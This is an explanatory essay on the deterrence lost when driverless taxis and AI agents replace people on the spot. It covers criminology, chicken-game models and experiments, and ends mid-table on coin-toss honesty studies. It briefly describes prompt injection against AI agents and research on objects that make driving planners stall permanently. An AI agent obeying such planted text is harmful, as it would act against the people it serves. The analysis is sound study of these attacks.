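# New attack surfaces that open when no human is physically present

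## What a person on the spot does to discourage attacks

Machines now drive taxis, guard goods, run shop tills, answer customers and buy things on people's behalf. The people who used to do these jobs also discouraged interference, though their job descriptions rarely mentioned it. In Denver, police believe that one man has stopped driverless Waymo taxis about 30 times since the service opened there in September 2026, boxing them in with his car and traffic cones and throwing eggs at them. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* reports that the police have photographs and video of him and have identified his car, but prosecutors doubt that he has committed a crime.

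In security, an attack surface is the set of points where an adversary can try to affect, deceive or damage a system. An adversary is anyone who interferes deliberately, including both people who throw eggs and professional thieves.

A machine or transaction can lack a person who is physically present, or one who reads and decides. A driverless taxi (robotaxi) has nobody beside the machine. Remote support staff may see through its cameras and talk to people near it, but they cannot step out of the car. In a transaction, there may be nobody who reads and decides. A purchasing agent is an AI system that searches for goods, chooses among them and pays; a customer-service agent is one that answers a company's customers and may grant refunds or discounts. When such a system acts alone, no employee or buyer considers whether to believe the offer or complaint. A shop without staff can have nobody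 on site and nobody reviewing its transactions.

### Guardians and place managers

The standard account of why presence matters is routine activity theory, which Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed in *Social Change and Crime Rate Trends* (1979). They studied the circumstances of crime, while most criminologists of the time studied what makes someone an offender. They argued that most criminal acts require a motivated offender and a suitable target to be in the same place at the same time, without a capable guardian. A capable guardian is a person whose presence or watchfulness discourages the crime. Crime can therefore rise when guardians go elsewhere, even if the number of would-be offenders stays the same.

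A guardian need not do anything to discourage an attack. The criminologist Elffers (2023), in *On preventive guardianship*, gives the example of a thief eyeing a bicycle left against a tree. When a neighbour comes out of her front door, the thief walks round the block looking innocent. She has prevented a theft without knowing it. Elffers places this effect in what he calls the imminence phase, when the offender is still making up his mind. What the neighbour would do once the theft was under way is a separate matter.

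Guardians often have other work to do. Bus drivers, doormen, receptionists and restaurant managers all look after a place, and the criminologist John Eck named them place managers. Douglas and Welsh (2020), in *Place managers for crime prevention*, define them as people physically and legally able to prevent crime on a property in addition to their designated functions there. The encyclopedia entry *Place Managers and Crime Places* extends the idea to buses, trains and ships, and lists the managers' functions as organising space, regulating conduct, controlling access and acquiring resources. Because crime prevention is additional to the designated job, a company that lists a taxi driver's tasks for automation will include steering, braking and finding the address, but may well leave out deterring people from throwing eggs at the car.

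Criminologists disagree about how much protection bystanders provide once an employee is gone. Felson, in *Those Who Discourage Crime* (1995), ranks people by their responsibility for a place or thing. Owners and their families have the most, followed by employees assigned to watch it, employees with other duties, and finally passing strangers. He expects people with more responsibility to be more likely to respond, and to respond more directly. An owner will speak to a suspicious person, while a passer-by who does anything will look for someone else to step in. The urban writers Jane Jacobs and Oscar Newman had more faith in strangers and neighbours, as does Elffers, who calls simple presence the most important factor in preventing crime. His best evidence is Danielle Reynald's finding that streets with more people visibly present have lower burglary rates, but this is a correlation, and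 he grants that researchers know much less about other crimes. A driverless taxi on a busy street has lost little protection if Elffers is right, but a good deal if Felson is, because the only people left are those with the weakest reason to act.

### The deterrent functions

A person on the spot does at least seven things that make an attack less attractive. These need to be considered separately because a substitute for that person may do only one of them.

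A person on the spot can witness an attack and identify the attacker. Burglars focus mostly on not getting caught, according to the interview and observation studies that Elffers cites. Cameras can record an attack very well, but identifying the attacker is harder. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, could describe the Denver man only by his ponytail and beard. Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026) noted that his car was traced to a company that leases vehicles to a rival ride service. A doorman or a bus driver on a regular route may already know who the attacker is. Even without a driver, there can still be other witnesses. *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026) describes an attack in Los Angeles, early on a Saturday afternoon, that a bystander filmed and that ended in an arrest.

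A person on the spot can make an offender feel judged, and people dislike being seen to misbehave even when no punishment can follow. Elffers suggests that disapproval from a partner, friends or colleagues may weigh more than the threat of the law. A taxi driver is none of these, so the shame is presumably milder. There may still be some, because Elffers includes queue jumping among the things people avoid when others are watching, and the others in a queue are mostly strangers. Psychologists have tested whether a machine can produce any of this feeling by asking people to report the results of their own coin tosses.

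A person on the spot can discourage an attack by resisting or reacting unpredictably. A driver may shout, get out, give chase or sit still, and the offender cannot tell which, so timid people can deter attacks as well as brave ones. Offenders also have some reason to expect a reaction. In a 2011 survey of about 4,800 Dutch people, reported by Elffers, 16 per cent of those who had noticed a crime from their home in the past year said they had done nothing; for public nuisance the figure was 23 per cent. The rest had done something, even if they only watched closely. A vehicle that stops for every obstacle in the same way creates no such uncertainty, and anyone in the city can learn how it behaves from a single video.

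A human driver can use discretion to break routine and leave. Tangermann explains that the Denver man's cones work because Waymo's cars treat them as marking a no-go zone. A human driver would get out and move the cone, or drive round it. The cars' lack of discretion matters more when they are carrying a passenger. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports on vandalism in San Francisco that left a Waymo passenger "helpless and in grave danger". A driver could have decided that getting away mattered more than a traffic rule.

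A person on the spot can doubt a suspicious request. Felson's example is the office receptionist, who recognises colleagues, admits clients and politely intercepts everybody else. At a help desk, it is the employee who finds a refund story odd and asks one more question. Developers can train an AI agent to ask that question too, so replacing the employee with an agent loses only some of this protection. But agents also face attacks with no close human counterpart. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text written so that an AI agent reading it will take it for an instruction, whereas a human shopper would just see a peculiar sentence.

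A person on the spot can summon help, and this can also be done fairly well from a distance. *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026) describes two 15-year-olds who were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns from a driverless taxi when the company disabled the car and alerted the police. The teenagers were unusually easy to find, though, because they were sitting inside the vehicle. Responding from a distance also takes longer. Felson warns that if it takes three steps of human interaction before anyone confronts the offender, the offender may already have fled, and Elffers notes that many crimes last less than a minute.

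A person on the spot can become a victim, and the law generally treats harm to a person as more serious than harm to a thing. The Denver prosecutors saw no damage, although Waymo, according to Stumpf, counts the cleaning bills and the time its cars spend out of service. If a driver were in the car, the same eggs and the same blockade could raise questions of assault or unlawful restraint, which don't require proof of damage to the car. Some offenders may also avoid facing a victim for reasons that have little to do with law. *Crime As Opportunity* (1976), a study for the British Home Office by Mayhew, Clarke and colleagues, mentions the traditional view that housebreakers avoid personal confrontation.

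### A model of the adversary's gain

One school of criminology treats offenders as people who weigh costs and benefits. Newton, in *Routing out the Hot Spots*, a study of damage to bus shelters, summarises the idea: the offender sets the chance of arrest and the other costs against the reward and the ease of the crime, then picks the situation with the best net outcome. The deterrent functions fit into a formula of this kind:

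E = B − qF − S − R

E is the net gain the adversary expects, and he attacks when it is above zero. B is the benefit, which may be money, amusement, attention or harm to a competitor. F is the penalty, and q is the probability of receiving it. S is the shame he expects to feel, and R is the loss he expects from resistance. A person who witnesses the attack, identifies the adversary or summons help raises q. F is higher when the victim is human. Discretion and doubt lower B, since the adversary gets nothing if the car drives off or the clerk refuses the refund.

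The figures in the following table are invented, and serve only to show the arithmetic.

| Situation | Calculation | E |
|---|---|---|
| Driver aboard | 20 − 0.1 × 300 − 15 − 10 | −35 |
| No driver | 20 − 0.05 × 300 | +5 |
| No driver, cameras restore q to 0.1 | 20 − 0.1 × 300 | −10 |
| No driver, cameras, but no penalty | 20 − 0.1 × 0 | +20 |

Taking the driver out raises the adversary's gain by 40, with 15 coming from the lower chance of punishment, 15 from the missing shame and 10 from the missing resistance. Cameras restore only the first of these. In this example that is enough, but the protection is more brittle because it now depends entirely on the penalty. If the penalty disappears, the adversary gains 20, whereas a driver aboard would make the attack a loss of 5 even without a penalty (20 − 15 − 10). Denver looks uncomfortably like the last row of the table, though according to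 Tangermann, the district attorney's spokesman told reporters that the office was collecting evidence of damage and looking for a legal way to make the man stop.

On the same numbers, removing the driver should change the behaviour only of people who value an attack at between 15 and 55. With the driver aboard, the deterrents add up to 55, so only someone who values the attack above 55 goes ahead. Without the driver, they add up to 15. People who value the attack below 15 still stay at home, and those who value it above 55 were attacking already. No formula can give the number of people in a city who fall between the two.

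Adversaries also differ in type. A prankster gains little from the attack, so a little shame or a small risk of a shouting match used to be enough to stop him, and he is the most likely to appear once the driver is gone. Vandals are similar insofar as they act on impulse. A thief wants something he can sell and will try to keep q low. A protester may benefit from being seen, in which case S is negative and a camera attracts him. A fraudster who works by text or telephone never had to fear much resistance, and the human clerk's main defense against him was doubt. Riders can also be adversaries, as the teenagers with the toy guns were. Some adversaries have a livelihood at stake. Tangermann raises the possibility that the Denver man is a rival driver with a grudge, but the only evidence is his car's registration.

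The q in the formula depends on the opportunity a person perceives, which Mayhew and colleagues distinguish from the opportunity that objectively exists. A camera therefore has no deterrent effect if nobody notices it, and a news story about an uncharged offender lowers q for everyone who reads it. The formula also does not describe some people, because they act without calculating. The Los Angeles attack took place in daylight, in front of a witness with a camera.

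An adversary who finds an easier target may leave a harder one alone. Criminologists call this displacement, and Mayhew and colleagues found signs of it in car theft. British cars had steering locks as standard from 1971. In London, cars up to three years old made up 20.9 per cent of a sample of stolen and illegally taken cars in 1969, before the locks, and 5.1 per cent in 1973. The risk to older cars nearly doubled, and the researchers thought it likely that some thieves had moved over to them. West Germany required locks on old and new cars alike, and theft fell by 62 per cent between 1960 and 1963. Introducing driverless taxis in a city where other taxis still have drivers reverses the London situation, because it adds an easier target instead of a harder one. Some attacks on driverless taxis may replace attacks on drivers of ordinary taxis, in which case a count that covers only the driverless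 ones would overstate the total rise.

### Attacks that disappear with the person

A driver carries a wallet and a phone, and can be hurt. Mayhew and colleagues' classification of opportunities includes the openings for crime that people create by being possible victims. Without the driver, B drops to zero for anyone who wanted the driver's cash or wanted to hit somebody. Threats of violence may make a frightened cashier open a till, but they don't work on an automated customer-service agent. An empty guard post has nobody to bribe, and an unstaffed shop has no assistant who might steal from the stockroom.

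The possibility that a driver will get out and fight helps deter attackers, but it also puts the driver at risk, because a fight can turn an egging into an injury. Automation can therefore increase the number of incidents while reducing the harm. Thirty eggings of empty cars may well be a better outcome than one beaten driver, and a comparison that only counts incidents will miss this.

The gain is only partial where people are still present. Barmann's passenger was still in the car, with no driver who might have driven them both away. An adversary at the site cannot physically attack remote staff, but can still try to bribe or deceive them.

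### What different kinds of evidence can show

Deterrence is hard to study because the attacks it prevents leave no record. Elffers's neighbour does not even know that she saved the bicycle. Researchers have to infer what a person was preventing from what happens when that person is absent, and every method of doing so misses something.

Game models calculate what each side should do, given the other's behavior. They can show that an incentive exists, such as the incentive to step in front of a car that is certain to stop, but not how many pedestrians will act on it. Laboratory experiments record real choices, and randomly assigning people to face a human or a machine can isolate something like S, which no crime statistic records. However, the stakes are usually small sums of money, and participants know that a researcher is around.

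Crime records cover real offences but depend on someone reporting them. In the English county of Merseyside in 2000, the transport authority recorded 3,116 incidents of damage to bus shelters, which cost about £400,000 to repair. Newton found 8 incidents in the police records for the same shelters and year. A bus shelter has no driver to call the police. Removing the person from a vehicle or a shop can therefore change the recorded crime rate even when the amount of crime stays the same. The rate can fall because the person who used to report incidents has gone, or rise because cameras now record incidents that a driver would have ignored.

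Incident reports from companies, police and newspapers are good at showing how an attack works, but they seldom include the number of miles or trips over which the incidents occurred. Stumpf gives Waymo's total as more than 270 million driverless miles, but that covers the whole fleet, and the 30 eggings happened in one city within about three months. There is no matching count of eggings of ordinary taxis in Denver. If the police are right that one man was responsible for all 30, the incidents are also better evidence of his behavior than of the public's.

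In simulated markets, researchers can present the same scam to an AI agent thousands of times, changing one detail at a time. This measures how easily the agent falls for it, but not how often real fraudsters would try it. Field trials come closest to answering that question because they compare real places with and without a person present, but they need to be large. Elffers gives the example of a relocated bus stop. Crime near any one stop is so rare that a month of observation would hardly reveal a difference, so researchers would need to study many such changes together. The effect of removing staff is also harder to isolate when companies install cameras, gates and new payment systems in the same week.

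## Game models of a vehicle that always gives way, and experiments that test them

When a pedestrian and a car reach the same stretch of road at the same time, one of them has to wait. Game theorists model this as chicken, named after a dare in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each driver wants the other to swerve, and both do worst if neither does. The model matters for driverless taxis because anyone stepping into the road has to consider that a human driver might not stop.

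### One round of chicken

Suppose that whoever yields loses one second and that a collision is as bad as losing C seconds. The table gives the pedestrian's result first and the vehicle's second, in seconds.

| | Vehicle yields | Vehicle refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian yields | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |
| Pedestrian pushes in | 0, −1 | −C, −C |

Let p be the probability that the vehicle refuses to yield. A pedestrian who yields loses one second, while one who pushes in loses pC seconds on average. The two choices are equally good when p = 1/C, which is 1 per cent at C = 100 and 33 per cent at C = 3. The same calculation applies to the vehicle. If both sides refuse with probability 1/C, neither can gain by changing its behaviour alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. They then collide in 1/C² of their encounters, which is one in 10,000 at C = 100 and one in nine at C = 3.

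The worse a collision would be, the less often the vehicle needs to refuse to give way. For a pedestrian who would give up a million seconds (about twelve days) to avoid being hit, one refusal in a million is enough. But if p is zero, pC is zero however large C is, and pushing in is always the pedestrian's best choice. The vehicle has lost its credible threat, a response that the other side believes will really come. In the net-gain formula, pC is part of R, the loss an adversary expects from resistance.

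### A vehicle that always yields

Pedestrians today usually yield to cars even where they have the right of way, as the planning researcher Millard-Ball (2016) pointed out in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*. They have far more to lose from a collision, and they can't rule out that the driver is distracted or drunk. So p is above zero in ordinary traffic largely because drivers are fallible, even if no driver intends a threat. UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change* reports that in Millard-Ball's model, the pedestrian yielded to a human driver but crossed in front of a self-driving car and won.

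Millard-Ball expected this to slow automated cars down badly in dense city centres, but he did not think that was necessarily bad. Planners could respond with fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalking, or they could accept that pedestrians would dominate and design the streets for them. Somebody who crosses early to save a second is hardly an attacker, but people who want to hold up a vehicle out of spite can do so just as easily.

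The argument depends on people knowing which cars will stop. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* notes Millard-Ball's caveat that pedestrians may be unable to tell in mixed traffic. Human drivers then give the automated cars some protection. If half the cars always yield and the other half refuse 2 per cent of the time, a pedestrian who can't tell them apart faces a 1 per cent risk that a car won't yield. A driverless taxi has little of this protection because the company's name on the door and the sensors on the roof make it easy to recognise, and the man in Denver evidently finds Waymos easily.

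Michieli and Badia (2018) modelled a similar encounter in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*. A cyclist at a zebra crossing can yield, dismount and walk, or ride across, and the vehicle can go or stop. The cyclist's scores range from −500, for riding out and being hit, to +20, for riding across while the vehicle waits. Stopping is always the automated vehicle's best choice, so the cyclist always rides. With a human driver, the equilibrium is for the driver to go about 3 per cent of the time and the cyclist to yield about 94 per cent of the time. These percentages depend on the scores, which Michieli and Badia chose themselves. In their simulation, collisions became rarer as the share of automated vehicles rose, even though cyclists behaved more boldly.

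They then added a fine of 15 for crossing without priority, which reversed the result, so that the cyclist yields and the automated vehicle goes. However, they assumed that the fine was certain. On their revised scores, a cyclist gets 15 for waiting in front of a stopped vehicle, and 20 minus the expected fine for riding. A fine of 15 therefore works only if the cyclist expects to pay it more than a third of the time, and any police force would find it hard to enforce the rule that often.

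There is some evidence that people learn to take advantage of such vehicles on real streets. Camara, Romano and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles*, describe an automated minibus that ran for several weeks on commuter routes in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. Once local people learned that it stopped for every obstacle, pedestrians and other vehicles regularly pushed in front of it. Some pedestrians did so for fun. The account is short and gives no count of these incidents or comparison with an ordinary bus.

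A machine that stops whenever somebody is in its way may make little or no progress, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) considers the extreme case in which every pedestrian behaves optimally and the vehicle never gets through a busy area. Waymo's 270 million driverless miles suggest that its cars are far from that extreme, and that most people don't delay them at every opportunity.

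### Sequential Chicken

In a real encounter, the pedestrian and the vehicle observe each other as they approach and can change their decisions. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) models this as Sequential Chicken, which turns chicken into a series of small games. The pedestrian and the vehicle approach the same point at right angles, along two lines of squares. On each turn, both simultaneously choose either SLOW, which moves a player one square, or FAST, which moves it two.

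Let y be the number of squares between the vehicle and the crossing point, x the number between the pedestrian and that point, and t the turn. The value v(y, x, t) is the pair of results that the two can expect from there if both play as well as possible. It equals the value of this game:

| | Pedestrian SLOW | Pedestrian FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle SLOW | v(y−1, x−1, t+1) | v(y−1, x−2, t+1) |
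| Vehicle FAST | v(y−2, x−1, t+1) | v(y−2, x−2, t+1) |

Each entry is the value of another game one turn later, so the calculation is recursive. It always ends, because both players keep moving until one of them has passed or they have collided. A collision means both are on square 0 or square 1 at the same time. The model uses two squares so that a player moving FAST can't jump over the collision area. A computer starts from these endings and works backwards to find the best strategy for every pair of positions.

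For example, suppose both players are three squares away, at the last decision before a collision. If both go FAST, they land on square 1 and collide. If both go SLOW, they land on square 2 and collide a turn later, because either speed then takes them to square 0 or 1. They avoid a collision only if they choose different speeds. Let C be each player's loss in a collision, ignoring any delay, and let d be the loss from delay to a player who goes SLOW while the other goes FAST. Each player is then indifferent between the speeds when the other goes SLOW with probability (C − d)/(2C − d). This is just under one half when C is large, so neither player can do better than choosing between the speeds at close to even odds.

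When the players are further apart, each yields less often, because the other may still give way later. The probability of yielding on a given turn rises towards one half as they get closer. Usually, at some point on the way, one goes SLOW while the other goes FAST. That breaks the tie, and from then on both go FAST, with the one who did not yield passing first. There is always some chance that they make the same choice on every turn. Fox and colleagues showed that when position is the only signal, optimal play must leave a non-zero probability of collision.

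The model leaves out steering, eye contact and horns. It also leaves out coming to a full stop, because two players who can both stop might wait for each other forever. This is a serious omission for driverless taxis, because they do come to a full stop and their attackers often rely on that.

### A test with a real vehicle

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, ran the first test of Sequential Chicken with a physical self-driving vehicle. The vehicle was small, with room for one person. When its camera detected a pedestrian on a conflicting course, the software drew FAST or SLOW from the model's optimal strategy every half second, and SLOW halved the vehicle's speed. The researchers set C to 100 seconds in the software. The 27 participants each made 20 crossings. The researchers told them that the vehicle would change speed to let them pass or to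 try to pass first, as a human driver would. A safety passenger would abort the crossing if the participant was in danger, and the participant would then count as "dead".

The system recorded 5,773 observations, of which 572 were conflict states, in which the pedestrian and vehicle would have collided if they had kept their current speeds. The pedestrian eventually won 57 per cent of these conflicts. That figure can't be applied to a real street, because the experimenter started the vehicle closer after a pedestrian had won and further back after a pedestrian had lost, to produce as many close contests as possible.

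The share of pedestrians who had yielded rose along an S-shaped curve, from around zero at four metres from the crossing point to almost all at the point itself. Sequential Chicken fitted this curve well, with a best-fit C of only 3 seconds. The fit was worse within the last metre, where the model predicts yielding about half the time but nearly everyone yielded.

Taken literally, a C of 3 means that participants would rather be hit than lose four seconds. Soni and Fox offer more plausible explanations. They had capped the vehicle at 0.2 metres per second for safety, which is far below walking pace. To slow the pedestrians to match, they made them take small steps with one foot on each tile. A collision at that speed would hardly have hurt, and participants knew that a person aboard could prevent one. In the fitted model, C also covers near misses, so it may partly measure the discomfort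 of a vehicle coming very close.

The safety passenger made three emergency stops. Each time, the participant said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without this safeguard. Three incidents are not many, but these participants could clearly see a human in the vehicle and pushed in anyway because that human's job was to stop. A driver presumably deters people only if they think the driver might not stop.

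The experiment is weaker evidence about threats. The fit assumes that both sides use the same C, but the software used 100 while the pedestrians behaved as if it were 3. In the one-round calculation, a vehicle that fails to give way 1 per cent of the time gives such a pedestrian an expected loss of only 0.03 seconds, so they should nearly always have pushed in. Perhaps they overestimated how often the vehicle would fail to give way, or perhaps surprise and ordinary politeness made them yield. A comparison with a vehicle that always gave way would have helped to separate these explanations, but the experiment did not include one.

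Earlier estimates of C varied widely with the set-up. Camara and colleagues had 16 people play Sequential Chicken as a board game and found that the players gave almost no weight to collisions. Collisions increased when the first player to cross won extra chocolate. Camara and Fox report a C of about 3 seconds when pairs of people walked across each other's paths in a laboratory, and a nearly infinite C in virtual reality, where a virtual car could hit the participant. The virtual reality experiment is probably the closest to a real street. If so, even a very small chance that a human driver will refuse to give way would be enough to keep pedestrians back, and a vehicle that always gives way would lose quite a powerful deterrent.

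### Threats that a company may make

A programmer could easily restore the threat by setting p to one in a million, but Camara and Fox argue that no company is likely to do so. If a vehicle hit someone because its designers had decided that it sometimes should, a court might treat the decision as premeditation, and a death as murder. A human driver who fails to stop through inattention may have the same effect on pedestrians' behaviour, but has not planned to hit anyone.

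Their alternative is to replace the rare collision with a milder, more frequent penalty. They mention horns, water jets and public display of the offender's image, and have studied driving uncomfortably close to people. Under the formula p = 1/C, a milder penalty has to be imposed more often. If a startling approach is only as bad as losing three seconds, the vehicle has to startle people in a third of encounters to deter someone who would save one second. Camara and Fox say it is unclear whether deliberately inflicting even small harms on the public is legal. A company would also have to startle many people who meant no harm, since its cars can't identify which pedestrians are testing them.

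Companies can make their cars less deferential without threatening anybody, for instance by having them change lanes more readily. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes two Waymos weaving through a San Francisco tunnel, to the surprise of the driver behind them. But a car that takes gaps more boldly may still stop every time for a person standing in front of it, so that person would still have the incentive not to give way in a game of chicken.

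### Punishment in the next round

A vehicle that can't threaten people during an encounter might make their behaviour unprofitable afterwards. In repeated games, players can sustain cooperation by punishing those who break it, but punishment usually costs the punisher something too. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, looked for the cheapest punishment that is severe enough. Their method is to choose the car's policy π_A so as to

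maximise V_A(π_A, M(π_A)), subject to V_B(π_A, M(π_A)) ≤ θ

M(π_A) is the human driver's best response to the car's policy, π_A. V_A and V_B are the expected payoffs to the car and the driver, and θ is a cap on the driver's payoff. The car's software picks the policy with the highest expected payoff for the car among those that hold the driver to θ or less, even if the driver responds as well as possible. Without the cap, the formula gives a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy first and the other responds to it.

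The researchers tested this in an online game with a one-lane bridge. A participant's car and an automated car approached from opposite ends, and the one that started closer had the right of way. Participants earned 13 cents a round, minus one cent for every two seconds they took. They could bully the automated car by driving onto the bridge out of turn, because it would back off to avoid a collision.

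The car's best policy in this game depends on the cap θ. With a cap of 12 cents or more, the car yields. Between 10 and 12 cents, it takes the bridge first regardless of who has priority. Below 10 cents, it takes the bridge and then stays on it longer than necessary. Cooper and colleagues set the cap at 2 cents, which made the car block the participant for 18 seconds, whereas the harshest possible punishment would have been to block the bridge forever.

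In the control group, 18 participants played 20 rounds against a car that always backed off. Another 37 played 20 rounds against a car that followed the ordinary rules until they bullied it, then punished them in the next round. If they behaved during the punishment, the car returned to the ordinary rules. About 15 per cent of participants never bullied the car, and the researchers left them out of the comparison because they never triggered the punishment.

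| | Control | Punishing car |
|---|---|---|
| Bullied once and stopped | 0 | 14 |
| Bullied more than once | 16 | 17 |

Every control participant who bullied the car once did it again, while 45 per cent of those who met the punishing car stopped after one attempt. A difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0016). Most of the others who met the punishing car gave up after a few more rounds. Only 32 per cent of the control group called their own driving fair, compared with 73 per cent of the group facing the punishing car. Large majorities in both groups thought the automated car drove fairly. Most of the control group therefore kept bullying the car, for a cent or two each time, without thinking their own driving was fair. Shame did little to deter them, although nobody was watching.

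The punishing car both blocked the bridge and honked. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate the two effects, though participants mostly cited the lost time. The researchers say that without the horn, people did not understand why the car was behaving as it was.

The larger difficulty is that each participant met the same car 20 times, and it always remembered them. On the street, a pedestrian may never meet the same taxi again, and the taxi may not be able to identify the pedestrian. In the bridge game, going first instead of second is worth about 2 cents, and the punishment costs 8 to 10 cents. Bullying is therefore profitable unless the offender expects to be punished at least a fifth to a quarter of the time. A fleet could raise that probability by sharing images of offenders between its vehicles, but it would have to identify people in public and keep records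 on them, and Camara and Fox expect data protection law to be an obstacle. The idea is more promising for riders with accounts, because the company already knows who they are. Even then, deliberately slowing the car would also delay its passengers and the traffic behind.

### How people behave around automated vehicles on the road

The games predict that people will take more from a vehicle they expect to yield. Evidence from traffic is mixed, and the largest recent study supporting this prediction is hard to interpret. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) used recordings made by Waymo's cars, mostly to measure how closely other drivers pulled in ahead of them. They found 706 such manoeuvres in front of a Waymo, with a median gap of 7.58 metres, and 3,172 in front of a nearby human-driven car, with a median gap of 9.57 metres.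 Among cars travelling at similar speeds, the difference was slightly smaller, with medians of 7.51 and 9.25 metres.

Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that some drivers deliberately exploit the Waymo, while others have learned that it brakes reliably. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations, and some details fit exploitation poorly. Gaps under five metres were less common in front of Waymos than in front of other cars (9.1 against 14.4 per cent). The median driver who cut in was also going about 7 kilometres per hour faster than the Waymo, so the gap was usually widening. As the researchers acknowledge, Waymos leave more room ahead, which may itself explain why people pull in. The recordings come from a dataset published in 2021, before the assertive driving that the Wall Street Journal describes.

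A field study that controlled the vehicle's appearance found no such effect. Jenness, Benedick and colleagues (2026), in *Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle*, drove a research car along a fixed freeway route in the United States, sometimes looking like an ordinary car and sometimes like an automated one. When it looked automated, other drivers stared at it for longer, took longer to pass it and occasionally photographed it, but they did not cut in or tailgate significantly more often. This suggests that drivers who may never have encountered an automated car do not exploit one just because it looks automated. The study does not show how they would behave after a year of sharing the road with vehicles that always brake.

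People may still need to recognise that a car is automated before they treat it differently. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) summarises a field experiment in which drivers following an automated car changed their behaviour only when they could see that it was automated. In another, 18 participants accepted smaller gaps around automated cars. The car's driving style also matters. In *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) found in a simulator that people responded significantly differently to automated cars that yielded, refused to yield, or adapted to the driver.

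Results for pedestrians conflict. *Wait or cross?* (2026) cites an earlier Australian survey of 493 people, in which respondents were more willing to make risky crossings in front of automated vehicles than in front of human drivers. But *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* (2025) reports a survey in which pedestrians were more cautious towards automated vehicles in all but one scenario. *Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads* (2026) reports a virtual-reality experiment with 54 people, in which participants also crossed more cautiously near automated trucks, which they perceived as riskier. These findings are compatible with chicken if people's beliefs differ. Somebody who thinks the truck may not see them faces a p well above zero. Exploitation would then spread as people learn to trust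 the vehicles, which is roughly what Camara and colleagues describe with the minibuses.

Norms of fairness may also differ between countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025) compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States, each playing a single round of a game for money with either a person or an AI agent. Americans cooperated less with the AI agent than with a person, while Japanese participants treated the two alike. The games tested trust and involved no vehicles, but like a street encounter, each happened only once. The results give some reason not to assume that pedestrians in Tokyo will treat driverless taxis the way pedestrians in San Francisco do.

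### Adversaries who want the vehicle to stop

In all of these games, the other person is trying to get somewhere, whether a pedestrian crossing in Sequential Chicken or a driver heading for the far side in the bridge game. Someone who tries to stop a driverless taxi has different payoffs, and most of the remedies fail against him.

For the threat of driving on to deter an attacker who values stopping the vehicle as much as b seconds of his own time, the vehicle has to refuse to give way with probability b/C, where C is his loss if it drives on. A prankster standing in the road may have a large C, so a small probability might deter him. But a person who places a traffic cone in front of the car risks only the cone. C is then smaller than b, so the required probability is above one and no threat of driving on can deter him. Punishing him by delay is counterproductive, because a car that blocks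 the road for 18 seconds gives him what he wanted.

An adversary may be able to stop a self-driving car without standing in its way. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for cases in which ordinary objects placed around a car would make its planning software needlessly cautious, even though the objects left it room to drive. They tested three planning programs from two open-source driving systems and found nine previously unknown flaws, seven of which could make the vehicle stop permanently. The researchers expected commercial systems to have similar weaknesses, because a company has much more to fear from one fatal crash than from many unnecessary stops. They did not test any commercial system, and their results are now four years old.

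They list business rivalry, politics and money among the possible motives. Crossing the road a second earlier would satisfy none of these, so offering the adversary a fair turn, as the car on the bridge did, would not change his mind. Someone has to remove the obstacle or get the car to go round it. Wan and colleagues describe a Waymo that got stuck near traffic cones, apparently with no attacker involved. Remote staff intervened twice and made matters worse, and the passenger's trip was delayed by more than ten minutes before a roadside team arrived.

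## Experiments on whether people cheat more when dealing with a machine

Most of the people who kept bullying the automated car in the bridge game did not think their driving was fair. They might have behaved better towards a person. Economists have tested this idea by asking people to report something that only they can know and paying more for some answers than for others. In the simplest of these experiments, nobody can catch an individual liar, so q and R in the net-gain formula are zero, and the only deterrents left are the liar's conscience and S, the shame they expect to feel.

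### Reporting coin tosses to a person or a machine

For *Honesty in the Digital Age* (2018), Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche ran two experiments with 848 people from the participant pool of two Zurich universities. In the first, 468 people, usually at home, tossed a coin ten times and wrote down the results. Each toss could earn them 2 Swiss francs (about $2), and a table showed whether heads or tails would pay.

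The researchers randomly assigned participants to report their results in one of four ways. In CALL, they told an experimenter the results in a Skype call without video. In CHAT, they typed them to an experimenter. In FORM, they filled in an online form, and in ROBOT, they called an automated system that asked for the results in the experimenters' recorded voices. In all four conditions, participants gave one-word answers and knew there would be no follow-up questions, and the experimenters knew everybody's name.

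Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but the extent of lying in a group is easy to estimate. Let p be the share of tosses that people report as winning, and m the probability that they report a losing toss as a winning one. Half of all tosses really win. If nobody lies to their own disadvantage, then

p = 0.5 + 0.5m, and so m = 2p − 1

An honest group reports about 50 per cent wins, which gives a cheating rate of zero. A group that reports 75 per cent has reported half of its losing tosses as wins.

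| Condition | Participants | Reported wins | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALL (person, voice) | 152 | 53.5% in 2013, 54.0% in 2014 | 7.6% |
| CHAT (person, text) | 86 | 55.9% | 11.8% |
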